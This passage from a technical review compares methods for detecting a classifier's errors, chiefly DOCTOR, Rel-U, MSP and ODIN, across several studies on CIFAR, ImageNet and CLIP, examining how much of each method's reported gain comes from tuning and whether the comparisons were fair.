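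Rel-U had the lowest FPR in 11 of the 20 combinations and tied with DOCTOR for the lowest in three. ODIN was best in four and DOCTOR in two. On average, Rel-U's FPR was 11.4 percentage points below MSP's but only 1.0 point below DOCTOR's.

ResNet misclassified about 460 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so Rel-U's 0.2-point improvement over DOCTOR corresponds to about one image. The 3.2-point improvement on DenseNet corresponds to at most 19 of about 600 errors. The reported standard deviations for these Rel-U results are only 0.1 and 0.2 points, but repeated splits of the same test images don't measure how much the results would vary on new images.

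Rel-U beat DOCTOR more consistently on networks trained with RegMixup, which adds blends of two training images to ordinary training. Rel-U's FPR was 1.3 to 3.6 points lower on all four of these networks, which were also the most accurate for each design and data set.

Rel-U did badly on networks trained with LogitNorm, a loss that normalises the size of the logits to reduce overconfidence. ODIN was best on all four of these networks, and even untuned MSP beat Rel-U on three. With ResNet and CIFAR-100, the FPR was 55.7% for ODIN, 58.3% for MSP and 65.4% for Rel-U.

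Results were inconsistent with Mixup, which trains only on blended images. On CIFAR-10, Rel-U did much worse than DOCTOR with DenseNet (an FPR of 37.6% against 24.5%) but much better with ResNet (19.0% against 26.8%). Rel-U becomes DOCTOR when λ is 0, so a search that included this value could have matched DOCTOR on the tuning data. For DenseNet, either the search left it out or the chosen settings worked much worse on the evaluation images.

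With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, MSP, ODIN, DOCTOR and Rel-U all had an AUROC of 93% on DenseNet and 95% on ResNet. Rel-U therefore has an advantage only at some thresholds, including the lenient one at which the FPR is measured. These FPRs do not show that Rel-U would help someone who wants to catch nearly all errors and will accept many false alarms.

### Ensembles and a small error-detecting network

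Dadalto and colleagues also compared Rel-U with methods that need more computation or use the labelled data differently. The first column of results below is for an ensemble of five separately trained networks, scored by the MSP of their averaged logits. The second is for dropout, which runs one network ten times with random parts switched off. The third is for a small network trained on the same tuning data as Rel-U to detect the main network's errors from its hidden layers.

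| Network and data | FPR, ensemble | FPR, dropout | FPR, small network | FPR, Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 25.5% | 30.3% | 37.3% | 18.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 45.9% | 47.6% | 78.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 14.8% | 25.8% | 33.6% | 14.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 37.4% | 42.3% | 63.3% | 32.7% |

The small network did worse than plain MSP in every case. This supports Granese and colleagues' view that a good classifier makes too few errors to train a separate error detector on. Rel-U makes better use of the same data, probably because its formula can only adjust the weights of class pairs. But the small network took its input from hidden layers rather than the predicted probabilities, so the experiment does not show whether another simple method that learns from those probabilities would do as well as Rel-U.

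The comparison with ensembles is less informative because the paper describes no temperature tuning for them, and because tuned DOCTOR, which learns no weights, also beat them in all four cases.

Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, gave results close to MSP's. Its FPR on the same four networks ranged from 26.8% to 46.5%.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

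A detector tuned on clean images may fail when the images change. Dadalto and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, to the CIFAR-10 test images. They tuned the detectors only on clean images and reported results for the strongest level of corruption, which lowered the networks' accuracy by about 35 points on average.

With ResNet and a tenth of the test images for tuning, Rel-U had a lower FPR than DOCTOR for 14 kinds of corruption, a higher one for four and the same for one. The average over all 19 was 60% for Rel-U and 65% for DOCTOR. The difference was largest for fog, where Rel-U had an FPR of 56% and DOCTOR 78%. The two were almost equal with random noise; under Gaussian noise, for example, Rel-U accepted 87% of the wrong answers and DOCTOR 85%. On DenseNet, the averages were 65% for Rel-U and 67% for DOCTOR.

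So the learned weights remain somewhat useful on damaged images, perhaps because a network still confuses many of the same classes. But neither detector would be safe to rely on for these images, since both accepted most of the wrong answers at this threshold.

In another test, the detectors had to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, with examples of both in the tuning set. Rel-U's formula works for any two groups of examples, so the method could learn directly from the unfamiliar images. Even so, its AUROC differed from DOCTOR's by less than one percentage point.

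### Where the improvement comes from

A calibration experiment helps separate the effect of the learned weights from the effect of tuning. Dadalto and colleagues ran both detectors without perturbation and with λ fixed at 0.5, before and after calibrating the classifier with temperature scaling. The last two columns of the table repeat the results with full tuning, apparently for the same CIFAR networks. All figures are FPRs.

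| Network and data | DOCTOR, uncalibrated | Rel-U, uncalibrated | DOCTOR, calibrated | Rel-U, calibrated | DOCTOR, fully tuned | Rel-U, fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 31.1% | 32.7% | 28.2% | 27.7% | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 44.4% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 46.6% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 24.3% | 26.2% | 23.0% | 24.2% | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 40.0% | 40.6% | 38.7% | 38.9% | 34.9% | 32.7% |
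| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.0% | 51.7% | 55.4% | 53.0% | – | – |

On CIFAR, the learned weights alone did not help. Before calibration, DOCTOR was slightly ahead in all four cases, and Rel-U was about level with untuned MSP in three of them. After calibration, DOCTOR was still ahead in three. Rel-U took the lead only with full tuning.

Tuning also had a much larger effect than the choice between the two scores. It lowered DOCTOR's FPR by 3 to 10 points, and switching from tuned DOCTOR to tuned Rel-U lowered it by another 0 to 3 points. So most of the gap between Rel-U and MSP in the main results probably comes from tuning, which MSP did not receive.

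For Rel-U, temperature is the most likely source of that gain. When Dadalto and colleagues varied one setting at a time, λ made little difference and a perturbation of 0 was usually close to the best choice. They note that Rel-U can therefore work from the soft prediction alone, without the network's gradients. The settings could still interact in ways this test would miss.

The exception is ImageNet, where Rel-U's FPR before calibration was 24 points lower than DOCTOR's, by far its largest advantage. But the ImageNet network was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 41 points, compared with 3 to 6 for the CIFAR networks. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 3 points and DOCTOR's FPR from 76.0% to 55.4%, which removed most of the difference between the two methods.

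The network's probabilities were probably too low. A ResNet-50 normally classifies at least about three quarters of ImageNet images correctly, so overconfidence could account for only about 25 of the 41 points. An underconfident network spreads probability thinly over hundreds of classes, whether its answer is right or wrong. With λ at 0.5, Rel-U gives no weight to pairs of classes that share as much probability on right answers as on wrong ones, which may explain why it worked without calibration.

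Rel-U's remaining advantage on ImageNet is 2.4 points if both detectors use the calibrated network, or 3.7 points if each uses the version that suits it better. This may be a real benefit of the learned weights, but the result comes from a single network, and the experiment did not include MSP. Fitting one temperature, which needs far less data than estimating 499,500 weights, achieved most of the improvement.

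## How the two methods fared in other researchers' tests

Other researchers have used DOCTOR, a NeurIPS 2021 spotlight paper by Granese and colleagues, as a baseline for their own methods. Three later studies compare it with MSP, and two of them also test Rel-U. None found that either method consistently beats MSP when MSP gets the same tuning.

### DOCTOR on 84 ImageNet classifiers

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, compared scores that need only the logits, using 84 pre-trained ImageNet classifiers. They tested DOCTOR without its input perturbation, so its two detectors appear in their results as the Gini score and MSP. They suspect that the DOCTOR paper found different results for D-beta and MSP because it used too few thresholds. They considered every possible threshold.

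Their measure comes from the risk-coverage curve, which plots risk at every level of coverage. Coverage is the share of inputs whose answers the detector accepts, and risk is the error rate among those answers. With MSP, one of the classifiers reaches a 2% error rate when it answers 62% of the images. Another, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never gets below 5%, however many images it rejects.

A smaller area under the curve means fewer errors among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage. But a more accurate classifier also has a smaller area, so Cattelan and Silva normalise it:

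normalised area = (A − A_ideal) / (R − A_ideal)

Here A is the area for the score being tested, and A_ideal is the area for a detector that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. R is the classifier's overall error rate, which is also the area for a random ranking. The result is 0 for a perfect detector and 1 for a random one.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that existing area-under-the-curve measures are flawed and propose a different one, which gives the average risk of an undetected error. Switching to it substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of their six data sets.

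Cattelan and Silva used 5,000 images for tuning and 45,000 for evaluation, and averaged their results over ten random splits. The table gives the normalised area for two classifiers. MSP was known to perform poorly on EfficientNet-V2-XL, but it already works well on VGG16, an older, less accurate network.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, temperature 1 | 0.440 | 0.184 |
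| Gini score, temperature 1 | 0.449 | 0.186 |
| MSP, tuned temperature | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gini score, tuned temperature | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Largest logit divided by p-norm | 0.169 | 0.202 |

At temperature 1, the Gini score did not beat MSP by more than 0.01 on any of the 84 classifiers. With a tuned temperature, the Gini score and MSP each improved on untuned MSP by an average of 0.058. These averages count losses and gains below 0.01 as zero, because a user could go back to untuned MSP if the tuning data showed no benefit.

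These gains also depend on how the temperature is chosen. Cattelan and Silva picked the one that gave the smallest area on the tuning images. The temperature that best calibrated the classifier gave gains of only about 0.037 for MSP and 0.036 for the Gini score. Dadalto and colleagues used a calibration temperature in their ImageNet test, so a temperature chosen for detection might have further reduced Rel-U's remaining advantage over DOCTOR.

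### Dividing by a p-norm

The score that Cattelan and Silva recommend doesn't use the softmax. It subtracts the average logit m from every logit, divides by a measure of their overall size called the p-norm, and takes the largest value:

score = max_k (z_k − m) / (Σ_j |z_j − m|^p)^(1/p)

The user tunes the number p, and trying whole numbers from 0 to 10 is enough.

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives its chosen class a logit of 5 and a rival class a logit of 4, with the other 998 close to zero. The MSP is only 12.4%, because those 998 classes together get 83% of the probability. If the rival's logit were also close to zero, the MSP would rise only to 12.9%, even though the answer would be much safer. With p set to 5, the many small logits add almost nothing to the p-norm, and the score is 0.94 with the rival and 1.00 without it. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 has a similar effect,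 giving an MSP of 85% with the rival and 96% without it.

This example illustrates Cattelan and Silva's explanation for why some classifiers rank their answers so badly. They suspect the cause is training techniques that discourage the network from giving all its probability to one class, such as label smoothing and Mixup. They found that the classifiers with the most room for improvement tended to be underconfident, although they had expected overconfidence to be the cause.

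The reported 62% gain is the fall from 0.440 to 0.169 on EfficientNet-V2-XL, and tuning the temperature of MSP or the Gini score achieves about nine tenths of it. Across all 84 classifiers, the p-norm score gained 0.069 on average, and 58 classifiers improved noticeably. Applying the Gini score to logits divided by a p-norm worked almost as well, with a gain of 0.068, but it also needs a tuned temperature. The simpler p-norm score has an advantage when labelled data are scarce, with an average gain of 0.067 from only 500 tuning images, compared with 0.053 for the Gini score with a tuned temperature.

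### Predicting CLIP's errors

In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) tested both of Piantanida's methods on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP converts each image and each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that an image and a text that describes it have similar embeddings. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with those of texts such as "a photo of a dog", one for each class. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, so MSP, DOCTOR and Rel-U can all be applied as usual.

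Lafon and colleagues' own method, ViLU, trains a separate network to recognise CLIP's errors:

1. It takes the embeddings of the image and of the class that CLIP chose.
2. It computes a weighted average of the embeddings of all the candidate classes. A trained component sets the weights according to the image.
3. A four-layer network combines these three embeddings and outputs the probability that CLIP's answer is wrong.

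The training examples are images that CLIP classified correctly or incorrectly, and the errors usually get more weight when they are rare. CLIP itself does not change during this training.

The table gives FPRs at 95% TPR for the average of 13 data sets and for two of them.

| Method | Average | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.6% | 68.0% | 71.3% |
| DOCTOR | 71.2% | 63.9% | 72.9% |
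| Rel-U | 68.6% | 47.3% | 85.0% |
| ViLU | 29.9% | 5.1% | 47.4% |

Lafon and colleagues conclude that existing methods struggle to beat MSP. The average AUROCs support this, at 81.8% for MSP, 81.6% for DOCTOR and 80.7% for Rel-U. But Rel-U had a lower FPR than MSP on seven of the 13 data sets, and the difference was 21 percentage points on the flowers data set. It did much worse than MSP on ImageNet, where it must estimate by far the most weights.

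The ViLU paper attributes these results to the "limited expressiveness" of DOCTOR and Rel-U. ViLU can learn that a particular kind of image is difficult, whereas they get only the class probabilities. On ImageNet, though, a network that used only the image embedding had an AUROC of 78.7%, below MSP's 80.8%. Adding the embedding of the chosen class raised the AUROC to 88.8%, and adding the weighted average of all the class embeddings raised it to 89.5%.

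ViLU's success is consistent with Granese and colleagues' argument that a good classifier makes too few errors to train an error detector on. CLIP had not been trained for these data sets and got 37% of the answers wrong on average, so it provided plenty of errors to learn from. ViLU needed about 2.5% of the ImageNet training data, or roughly 32,000 labelled images, to beat MSP. When Lafon and colleagues trained it on general captioned web images and applied it to 12 of the data sets without further training, its average FPR was 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for MSP. Most of its advantage over MSP therefore depends on labelled examples from the task.

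In another test, CLIP had to pick the right caption for an image from a batch of 1,024. Rel-U cannot detect errors in this task because its matrix needs a fixed list of classes, and the candidate captions change with every batch. DOCTOR can, but it was slightly worse than MSP on all three caption collections. On the largest, its FPR was 54.5%, compared with 50.2% for MSP and 21.2% for ViLU.

More recently, in *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) break CLIP's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret, and train an error predictor on them. They compare their method with four others, but not with DOCTOR, Rel-U or ViLU.

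### The dispute over fair comparison

Dadalto and colleagues criticize a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues for comparing detectors unfairly. The study introduced OpenMix, which trains classifiers with additional, unrelated images to make them less confident on unusual inputs. They say the study did not tune the temperature and perturbation for DOCTOR and ODIN, or run these detectors on the networks trained with OpenMix. Testing one detector on an OpenMix network and another on an ordinary network can't show which detector is better, because the networks make different errors.

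In their own experiments, they ran every detector on every network. OpenMix training increased the FPR in all 16 comparisons with ordinary training. With DenseNet on CIFAR-10, for example, it raised the FPR from 32.7% to 57.5% for MSP and from 18.3% to 31.6% for Rel-U.

Cattelan and Silva's comparison was largely fair, because they applied every score to the same classifiers and tuned the temperature for the Gini score and MSP in the same way. Lafon and colleagues also used a single model for all the methods, but they ran DOCTOR without tuning. For Rel-U, they fixed λ at 0.15 and the temperature at 0.5 for all data sets because these values performed best. Dadalto and colleagues had found that a λ of 0.5 or more worked better, although the differences were small. With a λ of 0.15, a pair of classes gets a weight only if it shares more than 5.7 times as much probability on wrong answers as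 on right ones. Neither Cattelan and Silva nor Lafon and colleagues used input perturbation, so their results don't test the reduction of up to 4% in false rejections that Granese and colleagues reported for it.

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, tuned both the temperature and the perturbation for DOCTOR, Rel-U and ODIN, but only the perturbation for MSP. Their ODIN is therefore a fairer comparison for DOCTOR than their MSP. The table shows AUROCs.

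| Network and data | MSP | ODIN | DOCTOR | Rel-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 91.3% | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 92.6% | 91.9% | 89.5% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 87.3% | 87.1% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 84.6% | 85.1% | 85.0% | 81.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 86.4% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 80.1% |

In Yan and Weng's tests, Rel-U's AUROC was 3 to 9 points below MSP's, whereas Dadalto and colleagues had found the two about equal. A shortage of tuning data may explain part of the difference. Yan and Weng learned the CIFAR-10 matrix from 1,000 images, on which the WideResNet would have made only about 25 errors. Dadalto and colleagues learned their example matrix from data with 244 errors, and found that Rel-U generally improves with more tuning data. On ImageNet, however, Yan and Weng used 5,000 images with about 1,200 errors, and Rel-U's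 AUROC was still six points below MSP's.

DOCTOR's results on CIFAR-10 suggest a technical problem. Its average FRR at 95% TRR over three runs with the WideResNet was 91%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. These figures are possible only if the detector rejected every right answer in two of the runs. The same is true of the figures for ResNet-110. The most likely cause is that Yan and Weng allowed temperatures as low as 0.2, at which many of the highest probabilities round to exactly 1. If more than 5% of the wrong answers are tied at the highest confidence, a detector can reject 95% of them only by rejecting every answer. The CIFAR-100 results show no such problem, with DOCTOR having FRRs of 51% and 49% on the two networks, compared with 52% and 56% for MSP and 46% and 48% for ODIN.

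Even this study may not have tested DOCTOR's perturbation as designed. Yan and Weng give one perturbation formula for all the methods, and it changes the image to raise confidence, as ODIN does, whereas DOCTOR changes the image to raise doubt. If their code follows the formula, they ran DOCTOR with its perturbation reversed.

Yan and Weng's own method supports the idea behind DOCTOR's perturbation. It scores an answer by its robust radius, the smallest pixel change that makes the network give a different answer. With a ResNet-18, the median radius was about five times as large for right answers as for wrong ones, so wrong answers were much easier to disturb. On the ordinary WideResNet for CIFAR-10, the robust radius had an AUROC of 92.6%, 1.3 points above ODIN's. Yan and Weng's main result, 95.9%, comes from a network they retrained to widen the difference in radius between right and wrong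 answers, but they tested DOCTOR and Rel-U only on the ordinary network. Dadalto and colleagues had objected to this kind of comparison.
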